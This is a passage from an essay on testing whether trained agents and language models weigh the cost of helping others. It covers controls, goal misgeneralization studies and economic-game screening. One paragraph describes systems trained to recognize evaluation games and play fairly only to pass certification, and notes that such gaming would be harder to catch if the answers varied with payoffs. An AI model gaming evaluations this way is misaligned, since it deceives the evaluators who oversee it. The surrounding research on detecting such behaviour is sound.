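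The break point is therefore close to 30 conversations. Nobody can calculate *w* from it, because there is no agreed value for the insulted agent's gain. The logistic curve also fits badly, because a value of *t* that matches the fall between 10 and 30 conversations would predict a rate below 0.1 percent at 200. The model's response seems to depend more on the ratio between two costs than on their difference.

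These rates come from three of six conversations. In the other three, the model intervened at least 80 percent of the time at every price, and Cassel and colleagues left them out of the curve. Including them would have put the rate at a price of 200 between about 49 and 59 percent. An experimenter who selects scenes because the agent responds to cost in them will overestimate how much it responds in general.

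### Three controls

An agent that doesn't help may be unable to complete the detour. To check, the experimenter can make the lever reward the helper instead of the partner and leave everything else the same.

This control also corrects for agents that misjudge costs. Suppose an agent treats each step as if it cost 1.25 points. It will stop pulling the lever for itself at a cost of 8 instead of 10, and for its partner at 5.6 instead of 7. Dividing 5.6 by 8 still gives the correct weight of 0.7.

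Next, the experimenter can test for habit with a lever that benefits nobody, for example because the partner is already free. The agent must be able to see that the partner is free. A few pulls are not evidence of habit, because the response curve with *t* = 1 predicts that an agent will pull a useless lever 12 percent of the time at a cost of 2. At a cost of 6, the predicted rate is less than 1 percent.

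The last control is to raise the cost of helping above any level used in training, because low costs alone can't distinguish an agent that weighs the cost from one that helps out of habit. When the partner gains 10, testing costs up to 20 would show where an agent stops helping if it gives the partner's gain a weight below 2. The experimenter should repeat the own-gain control at these costs, with a prize large enough to justify the trip, since an agent may also fail to help because it gets lost on a route longer than any it has walked.

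The table shows the controls applied to four invented agents. The poor navigator cares about its partner but can't find a lever when reaching it requires a detour.

| Scene | Weigher (*w* = 0.7) | Habitual helper | Selfish agent | Poor navigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gains 10, cost 6 | pulls | pulls | walks on | walks on |
| Helper gains 10, cost 6 | pulls | pulls | pulls | walks on |
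| Nobody gains, cost 6 | walks on | pulls | walks on | walks on |
| Partner gains 10, cost 16 | walks on | pulls | walks on | walks on |

Each agent has its own pattern, but the first scene alone would not distinguish the selfish agent from the poor navigator. The experimenter also has to vary the layout to identify the cue-follower.

### People helping on a shared farm

Osborn Popp and Gureckis, in *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, varied the cost of actions for people in a similar world. They paired strangers online as a red farmer and a purple farmer, who took turns collecting vegetables and carrying them to a barn. Each player's score was the number of vegetables of their own color multiplied by their remaining energy. Walking used energy, so picking up a vegetable for the other player normally lowered a player's own score. The instructions did not suggest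 helping.

Each tile cost 1 unit of energy for some pairs and 2 for others. Osborn Popp and Gureckis expected less helping at the higher cost but found no effect among the 314 pairs who finished. They caution that their design may have been unable to detect an effect.

Another possible explanation is that the energy the helper gave up, relative to the energy the partner saved, barely changed. Picking up a partner's vegetable saves the partner a walk. If every tile takes twice as much energy to cross, the helper gives up twice as much and the partner saves twice as much, so someone with a fixed welfare weight would behave the same way in both conditions. To change this ratio, an experimenter would have to make walking take more energy for only one player.

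Players did help less when the partner's nearest vegetable was farther away, which made helping more costly. In the fitted model, a one-unit increase in this distance multiplied the odds of helping by 0.45. But distance would also affect a player who doesn't care about anyone. Osborn Popp and Gureckis simulated players who always went to the nearest vegetable, whatever its color, and so "helped" whenever the partner's vegetables were closer. Unlike these simulated players, people were much more likely to help if their partner had just helped them.

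Some of this help may not have been a sacrifice. Passing a turn used 5 units of energy, and the game continued until both players' vegetables were in the barn. A player who had finished their own harvest could lose less energy by walking three tiles to a partner's vegetable than by waiting. Computing the best return with and without helping at each turn would show which acts were sacrifices.

### What a language model has to lose

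Most experiments on giving by language models use imaginary money. In one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model must divide $100 with another player, who receives 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. The price of giving is therefore 4, and an experimenter can set any other price by changing one number. But no money changes hands, so a generous answer costs the model nothing.

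Promising to pay language models doesn't seem to make them work harder. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Offering to pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect. The models had room to improve, since on average they solved only 25 percent of the sudokus and counted the zeros correctly 27 percent of the time.

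Even if payment doesn't make a model work harder, the amounts in a prompt may still affect how it divides them. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in choices about risk, removing the payment scheme from the prompts lowered a GPT model's CCEI, a measure of consistency, by only 0.004. Multiplying the imaginary stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000 made a Qwen model's choices substantially less consistent. An experimenter who raises the price of giving by inflating the amounts could mistake a loss of consistency for a response to the price.

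Other stated costs can also affect a model's choices. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would give up points to avoid described pain or gain described pleasure. In at least one such trade-off, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models mostly maximized points until the described intensity passed a threshold, then switched to avoiding the pain or seeking the pleasure. This shows that a model can respond to a stated cost, but not that it loses anything when it accepts the cost.

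Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tried to make the payoffs real in an early experiment, reported in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*. In December 2022, they offered tokens, the units in which OpenAI sold the use of its models, to four of the company's models. The more tokens a model chose, the more the experimenters would buy to use its services.

Johnson and Obradovich began with a control task in which the model's choices affected only its own gain. Some prompts asked how many tokens the model would accept and others how many it would refuse, so a model that always repeated the largest number would fail half of them. The most advanced model, text-davinci-003, maximized its own gain in 92 percent of its choices. The other three did so in only 16 to 19 percent of their intelligible answers, so any later sharing by them was weak evidence of altruism.

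The models then played a dictator game. The model text-davinci-003 gave a median share of 32 to 36 percent to another AI model, 24 percent to a charity and 22 percent to the experimenter. One of the weaker models gave exactly 1 token in 95 percent of its choices, perhaps because the prompt asked for a number "between 1 and" the total. The price of giving was always 1, so the experiment couldn't show how sharing responded to cost.

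Even real tokens may not have been a cost to text-davinci-003, because buying more of its services gave it nothing it could use, and it could not check whether the purchase took place. The model took the maximum, which shows that it treated more tokens as the better answer, but it could have learned this from human writing about money.

Another approach is to spend money on causes the model chooses. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) describes $4,000 in donations that researchers made after offering Claude compensation. Half went to a research center Claude had proposed, and the rest to animal welfare and global development. The offers did not work very well, and one hypothesis is that Claude considered $2,000 too little. If so, the amount mattered to Claude, but a model indifferent to the money would have responded the same way.

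A currency inside the experiment is easier to control, but the agent must have a use for it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let Claude models explore four rooms containing letters. They then gave each model 200 coins and charged 20 to enter the room with its favorite topics, but only 2 to enter a room of hostile criticism. Claude Opus 4 still read an average of six letters per session in its favorite room, compared with four in the hostile one.

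This may not show a willingness to pay ten times as much, because Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save coins and no indication of what they were worth. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not understand that one entry fee covered any number of letters. An experimenter could avoid these problems by letting the model spend leftover coins on something it reliably chooses when coins are free, and by asking it for its balance before each choice.

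When a language model works as an agent, helping can take up turns or computing time that it could use for its own task. Losing these resources is a cost only if the model then does worse at that task. Suppose a model finishes a programming task 80 percent of the time with 20 turns and 50 percent of the time with 12. Using eight of its 20 turns to help another agent then lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points. If it would finish just as often with 12 turns, helping has no cost.

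In one of Cassel and colleagues' experiments, a model had just enough time on a shared computer to finish its jobs before a deadline. Another agent then arrived that couldn't run anything unless the model gave up some of its place in the queue. This cost is more realistic than imaginary dollars, but the model's user bears it too. A model that refuses may be protecting its user's work rather than acting selfishly, and one that agrees is giving away time that partly belongs to its user. In the experiment with the insulted agent, the cost falls on other conversations that may also need attention, so a refusal could come from concern for others.

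An experimenter could separate these motives by varying who loses the turns. Helping might take eight turns from the user's task in one condition and eight turns from free time the user has given the model in another. If the model readily gives up its own turns but not the user's, the point at which it stops helping during the user's task mostly reflects a perceived obligation to the user.

Whatever cost the experimenter chooses, the experiment should include scenes where helping costs nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were told to maximize the group's total revenue, and they needed information that other agents held. Sending information cost nothing. Some models reached about 80 percent of the best possible result, but others stayed below 20 percent. A model that doesn't help under these conditions will probably also refuse when helping is costly, and the experimenter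 would be wrong to attribute that refusal to the cost.

### Varying payoffs before deployment

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose using economic games to screen AI systems before companies let them set prices or allocate resources. An evaluator would vary the games' payoffs, roles and wording, estimate a system's preferences from its choices, and then check whether those estimates predict its behavior in new situations. Certification would apply to one version of a model with particular instructions and tools, and would lapse when any of these changed.

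They had GPT-4o play three games with six sets of payoffs each and estimated how much it dislikes being ahead of the other player. This is the same kind of penalty that Mao and colleagues wrote as *β*, and it was 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. By the formula *w* = *β*/(1 − *β*), the welfare weight when ahead is about 2 for GPT-4o and about 0.3 for people.

The weight is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs. A model that cooperates regardless of payoffs will get a high estimated weight, as would a habitual helper tested only at low costs. Telling GPT-4o to be selfish shifted its average behavior a little but did not make it respond to payoffs. Training it on a few hundred choices that fit a particular utility function moved its estimated preferences toward that function.

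A company might try to pass the screening by training a system to recognize well-known games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing new payoffs and descriptions for each test, so that there are too many combinations to prepare for. They also point out that an evaluator can detect fair play that never varies with the payoffs. A system that had learned to vary its answers with the payoffs would be harder to catch, especially if the payoffs had no real effect on it.

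## Separating cost from layout cues

The cue-follower in the lever example responds only to whether it can see the lever. It appears to respond to cost because, throughout training, it helps when helping costs little and walks on when helping costs a lot. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on training robots, calls this shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

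### Why training can produce either helper

The weigher and the cue-follower make the same choices in every training scene, so they earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines two goals as ambiguous on a set of situations if the same policies are best for both goals in each situation. If the goals diverge sharply in other situations, training that guarantees good performance only on the original set can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in those other situations.

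Which policy the agent learns may then depend on which is easier. Following the cue only requires detecting an object, while weighing the cost of helping requires comparing the lengths of two routes.

A few training scenes that break the link between visibility and low cost may not change what the helper learns. Suppose the reward is the helper's own points plus 0.7 of its partner's, the goal is worth 50 points and is 8 steps away, and 1 percent of training scenes are exceptions. These are split evenly among hidden levers that cost 2, 4 or 6 and visible levers that cost 8, 10 or 12. The cue-follower earns an average of 3 points less than the weigher in these scenes. Averaged over all training scenes, it loses 0.03 points per scene out of about 43.5, or less than a tenth of a percent. A learning algorithm that gets close to the best possible reward without reaching it could easily end up with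 the cue-follower's policy.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard demonstration with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, it was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar coin example to explain the idea.

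An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13 percent of the time, while a baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An experimenter who tests helping also needs to know how often an agent with no interest in the partner would step on the lever anyway.

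In ordinary levels, an agent that had learned to run to the right would behave the same as one that had learned to run to the end wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. The training algorithm also included a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and its prediction was highest just before the wall. So the agent's policy and its critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

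Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is a small version of the crossed design that experiments on helping need, because it varies the intended goal (the coin) and the cue (the end of the level) separately. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports evidence that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

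Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line in 89 percent of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether color or shape mattered. In a third game, an agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

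Training can also omit the circumstances in which a habit stops being useful. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples in a gridworld with monsters. Shields protected it from the monsters but earned nothing. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

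### How many exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. The required share varies between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for following the cue can do badly at the intended goal. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner unless about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1 percent was enough.

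They also prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and training tolerates a shortfall from perfect reward at least as large as the share of distinguishing levels, some policy that follows the cue everywhere will count as good enough. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

Their remedy is to select training levels by regret, the gap between the best reward available in a level and what the agent earns there. A second program searches for high-regret levels to train the agent on. With the cheese in the corner, these methods worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. They did worse when such levels were extremely rare, because the program seldom or never found any to select. One version could avoid this by editing ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

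In the lever example, a hidden lever with a cost of 2 gives the cue-follower a regret of 5 points, so this kind of training would select such scenes if the map generator could produce them. The developers could compute the regret exactly with the same route search that gives the cost of helping.

A developer who trains an agent on scenes that separate the cost of helping from visibility can no longer use those scenes to test what the agent learned. The developer then needs test scenes with new layouts and preferably new cues.

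### Consistent choices about the wrong thing

An agent that has learned the wrong goal may still choose consistently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, each with a color and a shape. Some agents learned one target and others learned two in succession. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had seen, for 100 episodes per pair.

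They gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices in pairs they had held back. In 89.73 percent of these pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore nearly consistent, although no reward had encouraged consistency between new objects.

The agents' preferences depended on which features stood out and on what they had learned earlier. Shape generally mattered more than color, and agents preferred crosses to other shapes. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the agent favored color, so it is risky to assume which cue a new agent will pick up. Agents also kept valuing features of their first target after training on a second one that lacked those features. A helper that learned to pull levers in one training stage could likewise keep a cue from that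 stage through later training meant to teach it about costs.

Recent work on robots shows that models with high average scores can fail completely when their tasks are changed. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Many score above 90 percent on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success fell to 0.0 percent. Some models kept making the same grasping movements after an irrelevant item had replaced the target. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, and the models still carried out the original task.

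*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that the model OpenVLA has a total score of 0.52 on LIBERO-PRO without solving any test in which objects move or the task changes. Singh and Kanjilal trained a new model on scenes with randomly placed objects, tasks moved to other rooms and tables, and reworded instructions. It averaged 0.55 on the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, while the six earlier models on the leaderboard averaged at most 0.11. Part of that gap arises because the models received different instructions. The new model did worst on a set of tests that changed the objects' appearance, which its training had not varied.

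They also checked whether the model used the positions it received. When they shuffled the list of object positions and left the camera images correct, success on one set of tasks fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent. An experimenter could run the same test on a helper that receives the length of the detour as a number. Changing the number while leaving the picture alone would show whether the helper uses the number.

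### Matched scenes

Matched scenes are pairs that differ in one respect. To test a helper, the experimenter needs some pairs that look alike but differ in the cost of helping, and others that look different but have the same cost.

For the first kind, suppose the lever stands in an enclosure whose entrance is on the far side, so the detour costs 10 points. Opening one cell on the near side reduces the cost to 4. The two pictures are almost identical, and the cue-follower makes the same choice in both, but the weigher pulls the lever only in the second. The barrier should be a low fence or a strip of water, because opening a solid wall might also bring the lever into view. The experimenter must also check that the opening does not shorten the direct route to the goal.

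For the second kind of pair, the experimenter can mirror the map, recolor the walls, or move the lever to the other side of the route without changing the length of the detour. An agent that weighs cost should make the same choice in both versions. These pairs are most informative near the agent's break point. If a cue moves the break point from 5 to 9, the agent will still help at a cost of 2 and refuse at a cost of 12, so only costs between 5 and 9 will reveal the cue's effect.

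Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a larger matched set to show what their mice had learned. They kept the walls and the starting point the same in 122 levels, moved only the cheese, and mapped how well the mouse did for each position. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers moved a bowl, a package of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and left their old places empty, so a robot arm that reached for an empty place was following the old layout.

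Changing a scene's appearance can also make an agent incompetent. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A helper that doesn't help in a mirrored scene may also be unable to act competently there, so the experimenter should repeat the control in which the lever rewards the helper itself.

It also helps if the new scene is no harder than the old one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested game-playing agents on variations of Atari games, most of them simplified. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents had learned to use the paddle's position instead of the ball's. One variation freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball travels toward the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches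 the ball. Even the best standard algorithm lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, each tested with one variation. People who had practiced for 10 to 15 minutes did better on most of the variations than on the originals, which makes it unlikely that the variations were simply too difficult.

### Crossing cost with visibility

Matched pairs test one change at a time, while a full crossing combines every cost with every state of the cue. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a physical experiment that comes close to a full crossing. A robot arm learned to handle a banana and a watermelon, each with its own camera position and only one with a yellow tablecloth. In the test, both objects lay on the table, and the instruction named the one that had not been paired with that camera position and cloth condition in training. Because the camera and the cloth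 always changed together, a failure would not show which of them the robot had relied on.

No published study appears to have crossed cost with a layout cue for an agent trained to help. The following table crosses the two for the invented helpers in the lever example. The partner gains 10 points, and the direct route never changes.

| Cost of helping | Weigher, lever visible | Weigher, lever hidden | Cue-follower, lever visible | Cue-follower, lever hidden |
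|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pulls | pulls | pulls | walks on |
| 4 | pulls | pulls | pulls | walks on |
| 6 | pulls | pulls | pulls | walks on |
| 8 | walks on | walks on | pulls | walks on |
| 10 | walks on | walks on | pulls | walks on |
| 12 | walks on | walks on | pulls | walks on |

Each agent helps in six of the 12 scenes. The agents agree in the three scenes where a visible lever costs 2, 4 or 6 and the three where a hidden lever costs 8, 10 or 12. Training included these six combinations and no others.

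The cue-follower always helps when the lever is visible and never helps when it is hidden, so it makes no reversals within either layout. Reversals appear when the experimenter pools the two layouts. The cue-follower pulls a visible lever that costs 12 but refuses all five hidden levers that cost less. It also pulls a visible lever that costs 10 but refuses the four hidden levers that cost less. Counting the remaining visible levers the same way gives 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 reversals.

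An agent that flips a coin in every scene also makes 15 reversals on average, since there are 60 pairs of scenes with different costs and each has a one-in-four chance of producing a reversal. But half of the coin-flipper's reversals occur between scenes with the same visibility, where the cue-follower makes none. The experimenter therefore has to count reversals both within each layout and across layouts. The coin-flipper is unlikely to pass the pooled test by luck, because only 19 of the 4,096 possible patterns of answers contain no reversal.

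The habitual helper pulls the lever in all 12 scenes and makes no reversals, so its choices match those of a weigher with any *w* above 1.2. Tests at higher costs rule out some of these weights, and the control in which the partner is already free rules out all of them. The next table shows how the three helpers respond to each test.

| Test | Weigher (*w* = 0.7) | Cue-follower | Habitual helper |
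|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost, lever always visible | stops above 7 | never stops | never stops |
| Raise the cost, lever always hidden | stops above 7 | never helps | never stops |
| Count reversals across both layouts | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Partner already free, lever visible | walks on | pulls | pulls |
| Partner already free, lever hidden | walks on | walks on | pulls |

The cue-follower looks like a habitual helper if the lever is always visible, and selfish if it is always hidden. If the tests use only the combinations of cost and visibility from training, it looks like an agent that weighs the cost of helping. Testing every combination identifies the cue-follower, and testing with a partner who is already free identifies the habitual helper.

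A real agent may respond to both cost and visibility. Suppose its break point is 9 when the lever is visible and 5 when it is hidden. It makes only one reversal in the 12 scenes, by pulling a visible lever that costs 8 and refusing a hidden one that costs 6. Ordinary noise could easily produce that. A better approach is to repeat the scenes and add visibility to the response curve:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*wb* + *kv* − *c*)/*t*))

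As before, *b* is the partner's gain, *c* the cost and *t* the noise. The variable *v* is 1 if the lever is visible and 0 if hidden, and *k* is the effect of visibility in points. For this agent, *w* is 0.5 and *k* is 4, so seeing the lever offsets 4 points of cost. The training scenes alone could not provide this estimate, because their visibility and cost never varied separately.

Visibility might add a fixed 4 points to the break point, or it might raise the weight the agent gives its partner's gain from 0.5 to 0.9. Doubling that gain from 10 to 20 would distinguish the two possibilities. The break point with a visible lever would rise from 9 to 14 in the first case and from 9 to 18 in the second.

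Crossing cues with costs can detect only the cues that the experimenter includes. Each additional two-state cue doubles the number of scenes, so crossing three cues with six costs requires 48 scenes. When there are many possible cues, a more practical method is to generate maps at random, compute the cost of helping in each, and estimate the effects of all the features together. The experimenter can use the training maps to decide which features to examine, since any feature that accompanied low costs in training could have become a cue.

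### When following a cue makes sense

In the crossed table, the weigher pulls a hidden lever that costs 2 and leaves one that costs 12, so it must know the length of the detour without seeing the lever. If it doesn't, visibility is its best evidence of the cost. If all six training scenes were equally common, a visible lever cost 4 on average and a hidden one cost 10. An agent with a break point of 7 that knew only these averages and whether the lever was visible should pull the visible levers and leave the hidden ones, as the cue-follower does. The experimenter would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent didn't care about the cost.

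The helper therefore has to be able to observe the cost in every scene. The experimenter could provide a complete map or display the length of the detour on a panel, and should do the same in training so that the helper can learn what the panel means. The control in which the lever rewards the helper can then show whether it uses this information. If the helper also ignores hidden levers a short detour away when it would earn the points itself, the problem is in how it judges costs, not in how it values its partner.

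Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept following a cue after it had reason to stop. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and it earned points for each correct visit and lost points for each wrong one. In training, another player always visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent could follow that player instead of finding the order by trial and error. In the test, they replaced this player with one that always used a wrong order. Following the new player to the first few spheres was still reasonable, but the agent kept following it as the losses accumulated, even though it could observe its own rewards.

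A similar test would work for a helper. The experimenter could hide the lever and its cost at the start, then reveal after two steps that the lever is close by. An agent that weighs the cost would turn toward the lever if helping was worth the remaining detour, while an agent that had decided from its first view would continue on its original path. The experimenter has to recompute the cost from the cell where the information appears, because the best route from there may be different.

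Removing the cue altogether is of limited use. *When Listening Becomes Easier* warns that permanently discarding an input also removes information that other tasks may need. A helper that could never see levers could not use the sight of them as a shortcut, but it would also have trouble finding them.

### Which features are allowed to matter

Another objection is that the agent might care partly about visibility. Andreoni and Miller allow for this in people, suggesting that preferences over the two payoffs may be well behaved in any given setting but shift with its features, such as the rules, the degree of anonymity, the sex of the other person or the framing of the decision. They tested consistency in a fixed setting and left this idea for future work.

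The cue-follower fits this description because its choices are consistent with a weight above 1.2 when the lever is visible and below 0.2 when it is hidden. If an experimenter can let the weight depend on any feature of the scene, no pattern of choices across layouts is evidence against the agent.

Some features should be allowed to change the weight. A helper might reasonably give up more for a partner who asks for help than for one who seems content to wait. It might also give up more if it was the one that trapped the partner, or if the partner has gone without food for longer and so has a greater need for the same 10 points. Treating every such difference as an error would penalize an agent for responding to need or responsibility.

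The experimenter therefore has to state before the test which features are irrelevant. For the lever example, the list could include the lever's visibility, the color of the walls and which side of the route the lever is on. The experimenter would vary the cost while keeping requests and responsibility for the partner's situation fixed. The list has to come first because it is easy to think of a reason afterwards why a feature mattered. If an agent helps less when the walls are red, someone could suggest that red signals danger. That explanation would be legitimate only if red had indicated danger in training or in the agent's instructions.

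The experimenter also has to check that changing an irrelevant feature doesn't change a relevant one. A wall that hides the lever may also hide the partner, in which case the helper may fail to act because it doesn't know anyone is trapped. With language models, rewording a request can cause the same problem by making the other person sound needier.

### People also respond to the setting

People's choices in dictator games also change with the setting, so requiring choices to be completely unaffected by context would be an unusually strict standard. Much of the evidence comes from adding the option to take money. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found that allowing people to take their partner's money could reverse their generosity. He concluded that giving does not reveal a concern for others independent of the environment. Giving might be an artifact of the experiment, or people's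 evaluation of an option might depend on what else is available.

In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) repeated the comparison with students in the Czech Republic. The divider started with €15 and the recipient with €5. When dividers could only give, 64 percent gave something. When they could also take up to €3, only 42 percent gave, although they still had all the same options to give. The difference fell just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level (p = 0.057), but Abraham and Krčál cite an earlier study with a larger drop, from 74 to 34 percent.

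In two other groups, recipients chose whether to enter the game. The share of dividers who gave was 50 percent without the option to take and 43 percent with it. Abraham and Krčál suggest that giving is more stable when recipients choose to take part, as they do when they ask for help. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop was not statistically different from the drop in the groups where recipients had no choice. Adding the option to take also reduced the average transfer by about €2 when recipients chose to enter, compared with €1.50 when they had no choice.

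A person who gives €1 in the first game and takes €3 in the second may have consistent preferences, because taking wasn't possible in the first. Their choices imply that they like taking best, giving next and leaving the money alone least. Someone would contradict themselves by giving €1 when they could only give but leaving the money alone when they could also take, because both of those options were available both times. Each student in Abraham and Krčál's experiment played only one version, so the results can't show how many people would do this.

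The order "take, give, leave alone" is still strange, because leaving the money alone lies between the other two. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018), in *Welfare-based altruism*, argue that stable altruism can produce this order. In their theory, people care about others' welfare and not just their payoffs, and welfare depends on how a payoff compares with a reference point. Such preferences can favor either extreme over the middle. They reanalyzed the choices of 981 people in 83 versions of the dictator game and argue that the theory explains why people give when asked, avoid being asked, and take when they can. An apparent effect of the setting may therefore come from a stable preference that the experimenter has described too simply.

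The option to take money may also change what dividers think recipients expect. Abraham and Krčál asked dividers about these expectations. When recipients had not chosen to take part, the average answer went from gaining about €1 to losing about €0.70 once taking was allowed. If people care about meeting expectations, they have a reason to respond to which options are available. An artificial agent could learn the same kind of response from human examples, so an experimenter who adds or removes options should decide beforehand whether the change should affect the agent's choices.

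Experiments can also show which part of a preference the setting changes. Jakiela (2012), in *Equity vs. efficiency vs. self-interest*, varied the price of giving while people divided money that either they or others had earned. The source of the money changed how much weight they put on the other person's payoff, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to reduce the total payoff for the sake of equality. An experimenter could make the same comparison for an artificial agent by fitting the two-parameter utility function separately in each setting. If a new wall color changed the agent's selfishness parameter *a* but not ρ, the agent would still trade equality against the total in the same way, but would weight its partner's payoff differently for no good reason.

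## Simulated agents trained to help

Researchers have trained helpful agents by several methods, and the method affects what a cost test can show. If a developer writes the recipient's payoff into the reward, the reward determines the cost at which the agent should stop helping. An agent that learns from human helpers has to infer how much weight to give that payoff, and it may also pick up other features of the scenes where people helped. The same four questions, about consistency, response to cost, the size of that response and layout cues, apply to every method. Mao and colleagues' fruit-picking study appears to be the only experiment that raised the cost for trained agents in small steps.

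### Writing the other's payoff into the reward

In an early approach from 2021, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper to give another agent more choice. The simplest version measured choice as the number of states the other agent could reach within a set number of moves. The helper didn't need to know the other agent's goal, because more options are useful for most goals. But this objective doesn't count the helper's own losses, so they can never outweigh the help. A test that made the helper take longer and longer detours to help would find no point at which it stopped, unless the detour also reduced the other agent's options.

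Most later work adds the other's payoff to the helper's own. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used a five-agent version of Escape Room, the lever game in which an agent loses 1 point by pulling. The door opens if at least three agents pull in the same step, and each agent at the door then gains 10. If two agents are pulling and two are waiting at the door, the fifth can pull and give up 1 point so that the others gain 20 in total, which makes the price of giving 0.05. Several kinds of learner reached the highest possible group score of 17, but that score doesn't distinguish a welfare weight of 0.06 from a weight of 2, since either would be enough to reach it. The group score also doesn't show which agents are willing to give up a point. In the groups that escaped, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode.

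Most of these learners couldn't observe one another's rewards. Each learned to predict its own reward and used the prediction to judge how the others were doing. If an experimenter doubled the partner's reward, such a helper would have no reason to respond, because it couldn't see the change. In another game, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points each to two of the five agents and 1 point each to the rest. The two agents ate about as many apples as the other three, even when the learners could see everyone's true rewards.

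In biology, Hamilton's rule states that a gene for helping spreads if the recipient's benefit, multiplied by the recipient's relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's cost. Relatedness therefore works like a welfare weight. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds this weight into learning agents by multiplying other agents' rewards by their genetic similarity to the learner. If the similarity is 0.5 and the partner gains 10, the agent should stop helping when the cost reaches 5, which a test could check by varying the cost of helping.

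In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), feeding relatives evolved among thousands of agents in a large gridworld. The agents could recognize their own offspring, but feeding neighbors also favors relatives when animals stay close to their birthplace. An experimenter could distinguish feeding based on recognition from feeding based on proximity by placing an unrelated infant near an agent and the agent's offspring farther away.

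Wei (2026) trained agents on a utility function that combines concern for others' rewards with concern for equality, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. Mohamed and colleagues describe it as a CES function, the form that Andreoni and Miller fitted to their students' choices. In two games, Wei's agents earned more in total than ordinary learners and agents averse to inequality, and divided the rewards more equally. To test whether such agents respond to price as strongly as their training reward implies, an experimenter could offer them budgets at many prices, estimate ρ from their choices, and compare it with the ρ in that reward.

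### Rescues that cost almost nothing

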